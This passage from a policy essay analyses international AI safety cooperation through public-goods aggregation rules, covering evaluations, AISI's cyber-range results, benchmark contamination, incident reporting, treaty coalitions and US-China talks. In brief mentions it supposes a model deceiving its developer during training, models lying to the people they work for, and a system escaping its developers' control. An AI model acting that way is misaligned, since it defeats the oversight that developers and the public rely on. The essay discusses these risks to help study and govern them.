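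What companies publish seems to fit this pattern. Google shared a warning about training, and Anthropic disclosed its own errors. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and some of the code that OpenAI uses to test whether people can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. These releases help other developers oversee their models but do little to make those models more capable. They are weak evidence, though, because companies rarely announce what they keep secret.

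Governments have further reasons to hold back from joint research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help a rival catch up. Joint research could also reveal secrets, since researchers estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks may need detailed knowledge of those networks. The Singapore Consensus describes better prospects for sharing results that give little competitive advantage, such as some methods for testing models. It compares these results to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

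Even a method that everyone shares can make matters worse if it is only partly effective. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society. Suppose releasing a system brings in $1 billion, while an accident would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The developer expects to gain from release if the chance of an accident is below 20%. If the $1 billion is the only benefit, society expects to gain only if the chance is below 2%. A new method that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% would make release worthwhile for the developer, but the expected cost to society, including the developer, would be $5 billion. Making the developer liable for the full damage would remove the valley if the developer could pay.

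Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. Blomquist and colleagues mention trusted intermediaries that could pass on safety methods without revealing sensitive details. Such limits would keep some dangerous knowledge from spreading, but fewer researchers could build on each result, and the developers who most need a method may not be trusted with it.

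## Which rule does the science of evaluation follow?

Evaluation means testing what an AI model can do and what it tends to do. One test might check whether a model can break into a computer network, and another whether it lies to the people it works for. Without such tests, nobody can tell whether a safety method works or whether a model is dangerous enough to need one. Companies, nonprofits and government bodies all evaluate models, and the work consists of five tasks.

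| Task | Rule | What the result mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a good test | Better-shot | The best test anyone has made |
| Covering many risks, languages and models | Summation | The total amount of testing |
| Agreeing on common measures | Coordination, with a threshold | How many evaluators use the same measures |
| Applying tests before release | Weaker-link across developers | The developer that tests least |
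| Detecting and reporting incidents | Weakest-link across countries | The country that detects or reports least |

Wolfgang Buchholz and Todd Sandler describe disease surveillance as a weakest-link good, which is a close precedent in economics for the label for incidents. The other labels are inferences from what would happen if only the best or only the worst contributor improved.

### Who could have built the hardest test?

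In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI writes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models had no human help and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first got through an earlier, weakly defended network only in April, and it succeeded in just 3 of its 10 attempts.

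Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary users could do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automatic protection but no person or AI responding to intrusions. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and the network was smaller and simpler than those of most real organisations. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

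Few others could have built this test. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI also had pre-release access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Most governments with an AI institute are far from having this capacity. When nine members of an international network tested AI agents in 2025, only three ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

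Private evaluators can build hard tests too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tasks at four levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task at the top level. On Zero Energy, the same two models went from complete failure to complete success. Irregular's tests show a more gradual improvement and can still measure further gains. Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, which suggests that people are poor judges of which tasks are difficult for AI.

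Testing for dangerous abilities is a better-shot problem rather than a pure best-shot one, because a second test is useful even if another is better. Suppose the best test has an 80% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and a second, independent test has a 50% chance. Together they have a 90% chance of revealing it. Improving the best test by 10 percentage points raises that to 95%, while improving the second by the same amount raises it only to 92%.

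### Coverage adds up

Knowledge from evaluations adds up across tests, since even an excellent hacking test leaves fraud, biological weapons and deception unexamined. Ten risks, ten languages and twenty models make 2,000 combinations, and testing each one adds to what everyone knows. AISI alone studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The sum is weighted, because a widely used model deserves more attention than an obscure one. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests that show where to look harder.

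Test coverage follows the summation rule even when the danger follows the weakest-link rule. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that members of the institutes' network agree safeguards may work differently across languages. Someone trying to misuse a model can use translation software to write in the language in which it refuses least. If safeguards are weak in one of twenty languages and nobody knows which, testing ten of them gives a 50% chance of finding it, and each further language adds 5 percentage points.

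Two institutes that test the same model in the same way may cover little more than one would, though they can catch each other's mistakes. To divide the work and still catch those mistakes, they need to know whether their results are comparable.

### What the institutes' network has done

Government institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to work on this problem. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its stated aim is now to strengthen the science of evaluation and agree on good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United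 Kingdom is coordinating the network in 2026.

The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | A pilot on how differences in method affect results |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led a larger group | Mainly how well models follow safety rules in different languages |
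| July 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information and fraud, in nine languages, and cybersecurity |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise. But the network kept working on guidance, and completed its first best-practice document around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

The institutes learned more from the exercises about testing than about the models. In the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to run tests, and members documented their procedures so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the third exercise did not focus mainly on test scores because agent testing is so new. The exercise also examined how well AI models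 can judge other models' behaviour, with people checking the judgements.

AISI's April result shows how much a reported score depends on the choice of measure. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the network test in 3 of its 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. One evaluator could report that the model had solved the test, another that it scored 30%, and a third that it scored 69%. The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that succeeds 30% of the time per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. NAAIMES's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore covers the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them.

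### Enough participants, but not all

Agreeing on measures is mainly a coordination problem, because the benefit comes from making the same choice as others. Suppose ten institutes each use their own method. An institute loses 3 units by switching to a common method and gains 1 unit for every other institute that has switched. An institute that switches alone therefore loses 3 units. Once four have switched, each of the others gains by switching too, and if all ten switch, each is 6 units better off.

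Here an institute that stays out does limited damage. If nine institutes switch and the tenth doesn't, the nine still gain 5 units each, whereas under a weakest-link rule they would gain nothing. The damage does depend on which institute stays out. Many frontier developers are American, so a common measure for agents is less useful if the American institute uses a different one.

Coordination can also keep a bad test in use. A company may know that a popular test has stopped working, but if it drops the test, it can no longer compare its models with everyone else's.

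### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real open-source project, and a model has to write a change that passes the project's tests. It became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

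OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, so they rejected correct solutions. If a model could not legitimately pass any of the faulty problems, its score could not exceed about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

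The second defect developed as the test was used. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce either the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks, so the models had evidently seen this material in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems that are new to it, but its training data contained the answers to 30% of the test. If it gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, it scores 72%, beating a better model that solves 66% and has seen none of the answers.

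Published tests are therefore partly rival. Any number of people can read one, but training a model on its answers makes it less useful to everyone who wants to compare models. This can happen without developers intending it, because people discuss popular tests online and those discussions end up in training data. Faulty questions are a separate problem, because they were in the test from the beginning.

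Tests also become obsolete when models get too good for them, even if no answers leak. AISI's chief executive wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A stronger model can't improve on a perfect success rate, although its speed and cost can still show progress. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

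### Should evaluators publish their tests?

Keeping the questions secret helps a test stay useful for longer. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes how the American standards agency NIST took this approach in July 2026 with a platform that grades models on exclusive data. OpenAI also wants more privately written tests, though it admits that they take a lot of resources. Secrecy is also useful when the questions concern weapons or hacking, because a detailed test could help an attacker.

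But outsiders can't check a secret test. OpenAI could count the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could see every problem, and a secret test might contain as many faults without outsiders knowing. There is already evidence that secrecy affects results, since open-weight models were further behind closed ones on tests with private questions than on tests with public ones.

Whether publishing tests or keeping them secret is cheaper depends on how long a published test stays useful. Suppose five institutes each need a test for three years, and each new test costs $1 million. If each institute builds its own and keeps it secret throughout, they pay $5 million in total. If they publish their tests and each stays useful for a year, they need three, for $3 million. If a published test stays useful for only six months, they need six, for $6 million, and secrecy is cheaper.

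The institutes could instead share one secret test for $1 million, but it would be only as secure as the least careful institute. If each has a 5% chance per year of leaking it, the test has a 46% chance of staying secret for three years, compared with 86% if a single institute held it. The test could also leak when it is used, because evaluators usually have to send their questions to a closed model on its developer's servers, where the developer could keep them.

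Canada's institute proposes that evaluators be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. This seems sensible for most tests, because other evaluators can learn from a method without seeing every question. Evaluators could also publish old questions after replacing them, so that outsiders could check them for faults. In early 2026, the network still listed what to share as one of its open problems.

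### Testing before release

A test protects the public only if developers use it before they release a model and act on the result. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of producing a model with a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 80% of such flaws. If four developers use the test, the chance that at least one flawed model reaches the public is 8.7%. If the fifth uses it too, the chance falls to 4.9%. If instead only the original four use a better test that catches 95% of flaws, the chance is 5.9%.

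Testing is a weaker-link task because every developer's testing has some effect. Testing by a developer with weak models matters less than testing by one at the frontier, and the same is true of security.

Testing by outsiders is still mostly voluntary in the United States. The White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, but companies can choose whether to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not yet disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date.

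A voluntary scheme is likely to attract developers that already take testing seriously. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though people question both the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Progress at those two companies does not improve testing at a third that tests less. Zero Energy shows the same gap, because AISI had published results only for OpenAI's models and expected to test other companies' models later.

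Making tests compulsory would address this more directly. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But a legal duty is only as useful as the test behind it. If the approved test becomes outdated, every developer can pass it and the public learns little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related concern that companies' promises to let outside evaluators in don't guarantee useful results.

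### Detecting and reporting incidents

Some dangers will appear only after tests have missed them. Disease surveillance fits the weakest-link rule because early warning of an epidemic depends on the country where the disease first appears, and good laboratories elsewhere can't report what they haven't seen. Michaud argues in an article on emerging diseases that national surveillance is generally weak, which can lead countries to recognise a pandemic late. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, noted that international legal duties to report outbreaks were also weak, although everyone benefits from a warning.

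The comparison fits AI incidents that only insiders can see. If a model tries to deceive its developer during training, other developers learn of it only if that company tells them, so a country that requires no reports may leave everyone else ignorant. Detecting an attack on computers around the world is closer to a best-shot problem because any victim can report it, just as one employee can expose a cover-up.

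Reports of minor incidents also add up. Twenty similar failures at different companies reveal a common fault, even though each one alone may look like an accident. If a country doesn't report its incidents, some of the evidence is missing, but the rest is still useful.

Whoever reports an incident bears the cost of a warning that mostly helps others. Suppose a report would cost a company $50 million in lost business, while hiding the incident would cost $200 million if it came out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the company expects to lose only $20 million by staying silent. It would report if the chance of discovery rose above 25%, or if confidential reporting brought the cost of a report below $20 million. Better detection and gentler treatment of those who report can therefore both encourage reporting.

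A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These rules can apply to foreign companies that do business in either place, but they are less likely to reveal an incident at a laboratory that sells nothing there.

### Shared scientific assessments

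Governments also need someone to draw conclusions from these tests and incidents. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, brings together around a hundred experts with the support of some thirty countries. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. It summarises the evidence on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards without recommending particular policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members are to produce a yearly summary.

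Writing such an assessment is a better-shot task, since one good report can inform every government and a second mainly checks or extends it. Getting governments to accept the findings is a coordination problem, and much of the value may come from rivals starting with the same facts. The UN panel has an advantage there because nearly every country belongs to the UN. A smaller group of experts may find it easier to write quickly and plainly. Producing both reports is therefore less wasteful than developing two identical vaccines, provided the two groups don't repeat the same review.

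Neither can be better than the evidence available to it. If evaluators hold back their tests, the assessors have to trust results they can't fully examine, and if evaluators neglect a language or a risk, anyone summarizing the evidence can only point out the gap. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, AISI saw a model get through a weakly defended network for the first time. By December, it had seen two models defeat its hardest one in every completed run. An edition published in February 2026 could have included neither result.

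## Which coalition suits each kind of safety task?

No world government can make a country join a treaty or stop it from leaving, so an agreement on AI safety will last only if no member gains by leaving. Such an agreement is called a self-enforcing coalition. How large the coalition can be and how much it can achieve depend on the aggregation rule.

### When efforts add up

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models a treaty among identical countries whose contributions add up. Members do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. In one example, each of five countries can make a contribution that costs it 4 and is worth 3 to every country, including itself. A country that contributed alone would lose 1, so without a treaty nobody contributes. If all five contributed, each would gain 11.

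Only two of the five countries sign. The two members gain 2 each, while the three outsiders contribute nothing and gain 6 each. A third country would gain only 5 if it joined, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop contributing too. Together the five countries gain 22 out of a possible 55.

Threatening to end the treaty if any country left would not keep all five in, because nobody would believe the threat. The remaining four would gain 8 each by continuing and nothing by stopping. The threat is believable only if contributing is barely worthwhile. If a contribution cost 14 instead of 4, four countries would lose 2 each by continuing without the fifth, so they would stop. All five would then sign, but they would gain only 1 each. Barrett concludes that a treaty can keep all of the world's 200 or so countries fully cooperating only when they have little to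 gain from it.

A few countries will probably pay for most of the work in summation tasks, such as testing models in many languages. If nearly every government signs a declaration on testing, that may be because it requires very little of them.

Barrett's model is more encouraging about small groups, since two countries can always sustain full cooperation, however much they have to gain. A treaty that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating, because a cheat does no more harm than a country that leaves. But the model assumes that countries can see what the others do, and countries can hide AI training.

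### When the smallest effort counts

Caparrós and Finus study which agreements last under the weakest-link rule in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (2016). Identical countries need no agreement, because they all want the same level of provision and none gains by providing less. This assumes they settle on the best equilibrium, which large groups in laboratory experiments rarely do. Caparrós and Finus also consider the case where coordination gets worse as the number of actors grows and a coalition counts as one actor. The only stable coalition then contains every country, so identical countries may still need an agreement to reassure one another.

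Unequal countries need an agreement, but they can't sustain one without payments between members. An agreement that raises the level of effort has to include the country that wants the lowest level, and that country would be better off outside. In the earlier example of countries A, B and C, which value avoiding an accident at 8, 4 and 2, the best common effort would cut C's payoff from 0.31 to 0.03, so C would leave.

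Payments can keep such a country in the coalition, but each member has to end up with at least what it would get by leaving while the others stayed together. Caparrós and Finus prove that when payments are possible, unequal countries can always form some stable coalition that raises the level. Under some kinds of inequality, even the coalition of all countries is stable. The table below shows this for variations on the example, using numbers that do not come from their paper.

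| Value of avoiding an accident to A, B and C | Joint gain from full cooperation | Left over after each member gets what it could by leaving | Can all three stay together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 and 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 8, 4 and 2 | 1.46 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 6, 6 and 2 | 1.46 | −0.16 | No |
| 8, 3 and 3 | 0.34 | 0.34 | Yes |

When the values are 10, 2 and 2, A would lose about 2 by leaving, because the other two would then settle for safety of 0.50. That loss is much larger than the 0.28 A would have to give each of them to stay.

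When A, B and C have values of 6, 6 and 2, A can leave the coalition and rely on B, which still wants a high level of safety and will pay C to provide it. Safety falls only from 0.79 to 0.75, and A loses just 0.06 by leaving. B is in the same position, so together they would pay at most 0.12 to keep the full coalition, but C needs 0.28. Either A or B could still form a stable coalition with C, while the other got safety of 0.75 without paying C. Free-riding can therefore return under the weakest-link rule, because a country can match the others' efforts and still leave the payments to another country.

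A coalition is therefore most stable when one country cares far more about safety than the rest and the others want similar levels. The hardest case is when one country wants far less safety than several keen ones, because it needs a large payment and no keen country has much reason to make it. Changing the values from 8, 4 and 2 to 8, 3 and 3 makes the coalition more stable but leaves less to gain, since the three countries would reach a safety level of 0.67 without an agreement. Caparrós and Finus find that the kinds of inequality that make a coalition stable tend to be those where cooperation achieves little.

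Adding a member can also make a weakest-link coalition more stable. In one example, three countries with modest interests can't sustain an agreement alone, but they can once a fourth country with about twice their interest joins and helps to pay.

For AI, this makes having two great powers with similar interests a disadvantage. If the United States and China both wanted smaller countries to get better at detecting and reporting AI incidents, each might leave the other to pay for it. A further penalty for staying out of the coalition, such as a loss of trade, could keep both in.

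### When one provider is enough

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, describes best-shot goods as ones that countries can supply "unilaterally or minilaterally", meaning alone or in a small group. Countries still have to choose a provider, share the cost and make sure others can use the result, but they don't need a treaty with wide membership.

Choosing the provider can matter more than raising extra money. In the example with values of 8, 4 and 2, suppose A and B agree to pay jointly for a best-shot good. If A would have done the work anyway, the agreement raises safety from 0.875 to 0.92 and adds only 0.09 to their combined payoff, compared with 0.90 if A would have left the work to B.

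Sharing the cost is easiest when the project can't go ahead without every partner. Suppose a research laboratory costs $10 billion and is worth $6 billion to one country, $3 billion to a second and $2 billion to a third. No two of them would build it without the other, so each has a reason to join. If the cost fell to $8 billion, the country with the smallest stake could stay out and let the other two build it.

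A joint AI safety laboratory would face this problem even if it looked for only one good method, because it would have to fund several teams. In the earlier example of five countries that share the benefits of research equally, a joint laboratory would pay for all eleven worthwhile teams. If one country left, the other four would still pay for ten, and the chance of success would fall only from 91% to 89%. The country that left would save more than the cost of two teams and lose benefits worth about a fifth of the cost of one team.

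The laboratory could discourage members from leaving by sharing its results only with them. That works for a commercial product, but a safety method does the most good when careless developers outside the coalition use it too. It may be better to publish the safety methods and give members something else that outsiders lack, such as computing time or a say in the research programme.

International laboratories can also be slow. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, notes that the fusion project ITER, in which rival powers share the cost, is nine years behind schedule. A similar delay would defeat the purpose of a laboratory meant to solve a problem before AI companies built much more powerful systems. Independent national teams working on different ideas might be quicker and less likely to make the same mistake.

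### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. Nearly every country joined, and the treaty went on to phase out the most harmful substances. The theory might lead us to expect a small coalition or a weak treaty here, because the benefit depends on the total of all countries' cuts.

Three features of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) helped. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Members then had a year to ban imports of those chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Developing countries that used very little could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries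 cover poorer countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

Barrett's five countries can show how the entry threshold and the trade ban work together. Suppose trade with each other country is worth 0.6, and members trade only with members. Trade aside, joining leaves a country 1 worse off, because its contribution costs 4 and returns 3 to it. If there are two members, a third country would gain two trading partners and lose two by joining, so it would still be 1 worse off. If there are three members, a fourth would gain three partners and lose one, leaving it 0.2 better off. The fifth would then gain 1.4. If the treaty takes effect only after three countries ratify, no country has to contribute or give up trade until enough have ratified to make joining worthwhile for the rest.

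A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may not believe the threat. The treaty's members never had to carry out this threat, and Barrett thinks outsiders believed it because the ban also stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But the country would have had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could demand a generous new limit before agreeing to the next period's terms. Canada ratified the treaty, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target.

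The Montreal Protocol addressed an easier problem. The benefits of a ban were so large compared with the costs that, in Barrett's judgement, every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The companies that made the banned chemicals were also best placed to sell the replacements, whereas AI developers that slowed down would have no comparable new product to make up for it.

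Barrett advised splitting climate change into separate but linked agreements, each enforced in the way that suits it. The Kyoto Protocol put six kinds of greenhouse gas into one agreement, which he thought left it dependent on its weakest means of enforcement. AI safety tasks differ at least as much as greenhouse gases do. A single AI treaty covering chips, testing and research would have to find one bargain for tasks that need different members.

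### A club of chip suppliers

Some chip controls already resemble a small coalition whose members supply an input that buyers can't replace. Each member could earn a great deal by selling to the restricted buyers. The United States has mostly used threats to keep its allies in the coalition, but the weakest-link results suggest that compensating the countries that lose the most sales might work better.

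The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was meant to get outsiders to join, and members could exempt a country that had not joined but was obeying the rules. China, by contrast, cannot regain access to the most advanced chips by promising to use them safely. A chip club modeled on Montreal would sell to any country that accepted limits on dangerous training runs and let inspectors verify compliance. That would give outsiders a reason to comply, but members would give up some of their lead.

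Barrett warned that harsh trade restrictions are often not credible, and that countries may see them as illegitimate and retaliate. Asia Times (2026) describes a Chinese consensus that further restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. If that is right, the club's best chance to trade access to its chips for inspections is before buyers can do without them.

### What could rivals work on together?

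Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical cooperation between rivals. They consider whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, help one side catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Why share it | Main danger | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of verifying claims about models and data centres | Both sides can trust a method they built together | Inspectors may learn secrets, or a partner may hide a way to cheat | Better |
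| Common protocols, such as safety frameworks | They mostly record what both sides already know | Countries may push standards that favour their own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster | Partners pool costs and can compare results | The same computers can help build dangerous systems | Worse |
| Evaluation methods | Countries can use each other's tests | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities can also make it more useful to a rival | Worse |

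The comparison covers only risks, not benefits, so a riskier area could still be worth pursuing. The risks also vary within each area. For example, testing whether a model gives false or biased answers reveals fewer secrets than testing whether it can attack a computer network.

Bucknall and colleagues draw a lesson about verification from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors could learn little beyond what the treaty allowed. Rivals could similarly design a device that shows how much computing power a training run used without revealing what the model learned. They could publish the design and pay outsiders to find faults, which would make it harder for either side to hide a backdoor.

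A good verification method is a best-shot good, and one country could do the technical work. But a method that a country built alone might be useless because its rival wouldn't trust it, so a joint effort is better. A jointly built method would also let each side see what the other does, which Barrett's two-country model assumes they can already do.

### Talks between the United States and China

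The two governments took a small step in this direction in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls it the AI Dialogue.

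Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

A channel for reporting AI incidents suits a coalition of two countries, because each learns about dangers that only the other's developers can see, and neither has to limit its own development. But the two countries need to agree on what counts as an incident and what a report should contain. Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an AI incident among the protocols that rivals could write together.

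Earlier talks show that a meeting can achieve little without preparation. At Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the new dialogue avoid this mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) adds that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. These agencies would have to do much more for a mutual slowdown than for an incident channel, because each government would have to show that its own companies were complying.

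### Agreements between developers

The leading developers could form a smaller coalition than any treaty between governments. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint slowdown looks much like an agreement to produce less.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slowing down AI was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

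Public statements are valuable in a weakest-link task because they reassure companies that would be careful if they expected others to be. A company can provide that reassurance by offering to slow down if its rivals do, but the offer resembles an invitation to collude, and a plaintiff could cite it in an antitrust lawsuit. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make executives less willing to speak publicly.

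The legal risk probably depends on the task. Agreeing on a date for the next training run restricts competition in a way that sharing a warning about a training error does not. Developers could avoid much of this risk if a law set the pace for all of them, as Amodei proposes, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. Within one country, such a law would also remove the need for a self-enforcing coalition.

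### Does this language let developers off too lightly?

A frontier developer creates much of the danger that its safety work reduces, whereas Hirshleifer's islanders face a sea that none of them created. Calling safety a public good can suggest that everybody ought to help pay for it, and can make a developer's ordinary care look like generosity. A developer might even use the weakest-link label as an excuse, arguing that its own safety hardly matters while somebody else's is worse.

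Payments can also reward the wrong behaviour. Barrett writes that, under the Kyoto Protocol, some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from credits for cutting emissions of a by-product gas as from selling refrigerant. That gave them a reason to produce more refrigerant, and therefore more of the gas.

An aggregation rule identifies whose effort would change the result, but not who should pay for it. A negligence rule can make a careless developer pay for its own improvement. The Montreal Protocol divided the costs by circumstance, requiring rich countries to make cuts earlier and help poorer ones comply. An AI agreement could put legal duties on frontier developers and reserve payments for countries that had little part in creating the danger, such as a small state that can't afford to investigate incidents.

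The excuse about weaker rivals also fails when risks multiply, because every developer then adds some danger of its own. But the objection counts against some subsidies, such as Thiergart's suggestion of cheaper electricity for companies that reach a given security level. That is harder to defend than requiring the security, at least when those companies can afford it.

### Are rivals' interests too far apart?

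A treaty has to leave every member better off, but the United States and China may each value a lead in AI more than any shared safety gain. Their diplomacy gives this some support. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes G7, United Nations and Chinese-hosted meetings on AI within a few weeks of one another. Governments that can choose between forums may also find it harder to agree on common measures.

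Still, countries that oppose each other on most things can share an interest in avoiding a particular disaster. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for them. It did not need a treaty or anything in return, because an accidental Soviet detonation would have been dangerous for Americans too. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

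This was a best-shot good that one rival supplied to another, and a method for stopping an AI system from escaping its developers' control could be shared in the same way. Sharing would be harder if the method also made the system more useful, as alignment methods often do.

The objection is much stronger against a mutual slowdown, which requires both countries to give up something they want and to trust that the other is doing the same. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests during the Cold War, which helped later arms control agreements. But AI training is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, so a slowdown would need better verification than the two countries have now.

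## Where should international assistance go, and in what form?

Countries that can't agree on a treaty can still pay for safety measures abroad. As a first approximation based on the aggregation rules, money for a weakest-link good should go to the least capable contributor, and money for a best-shot good to the most capable. For a summation good, it may not matter who gets the money.

### Why a gift can change nothing

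In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) asked how a self-interested rich country should support a public good it shares with a poor one. It can give the poor country money, contribute to the good directly, or both. If the total supply is the sum of the two countries' contributions and both can produce the good at the same cost, the choice makes no difference as long as both contribute. Economists call this the neutrality result.

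Suppose two countries have incomes of 10 and 8, and each one's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the total contribution. In equilibrium the first contributes 4 and the second 2, so the total is 6 and each country's private spending is also 6. If the first then gives the second 1 unit of income, both contribute 3. The total and each country's private spending stay at 6, because the giver cuts its contribution by the amount of the gift and the recipient raises its own by the same amount.

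Neutrality fails when one country can contribute more cheaply than another. Jayaraman and Kanbur suggest that the United States should reduce its own greenhouse gas emissions if it can do so at a lower cost than Bangladesh, but that it has to pay Brazil to protect wildlife in the Amazon. Sandler notes that neutrality also fails when income moves from a country that contributes nothing to one that contributes, because this raises the total.

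Under the weakest-link rule, a rich country may gain by giving money to a poor one. Suppose payoffs are calculated as before, but only the smaller contribution counts and the incomes are 16 and 2. The poor country contributes 1 and the rich country matches it, which gives the rich country a payoff of 15 and the poor country a payoff of 1. If the rich country first gives the poor country 4, both contribute 3, and their payoffs rise to 27 and 9.

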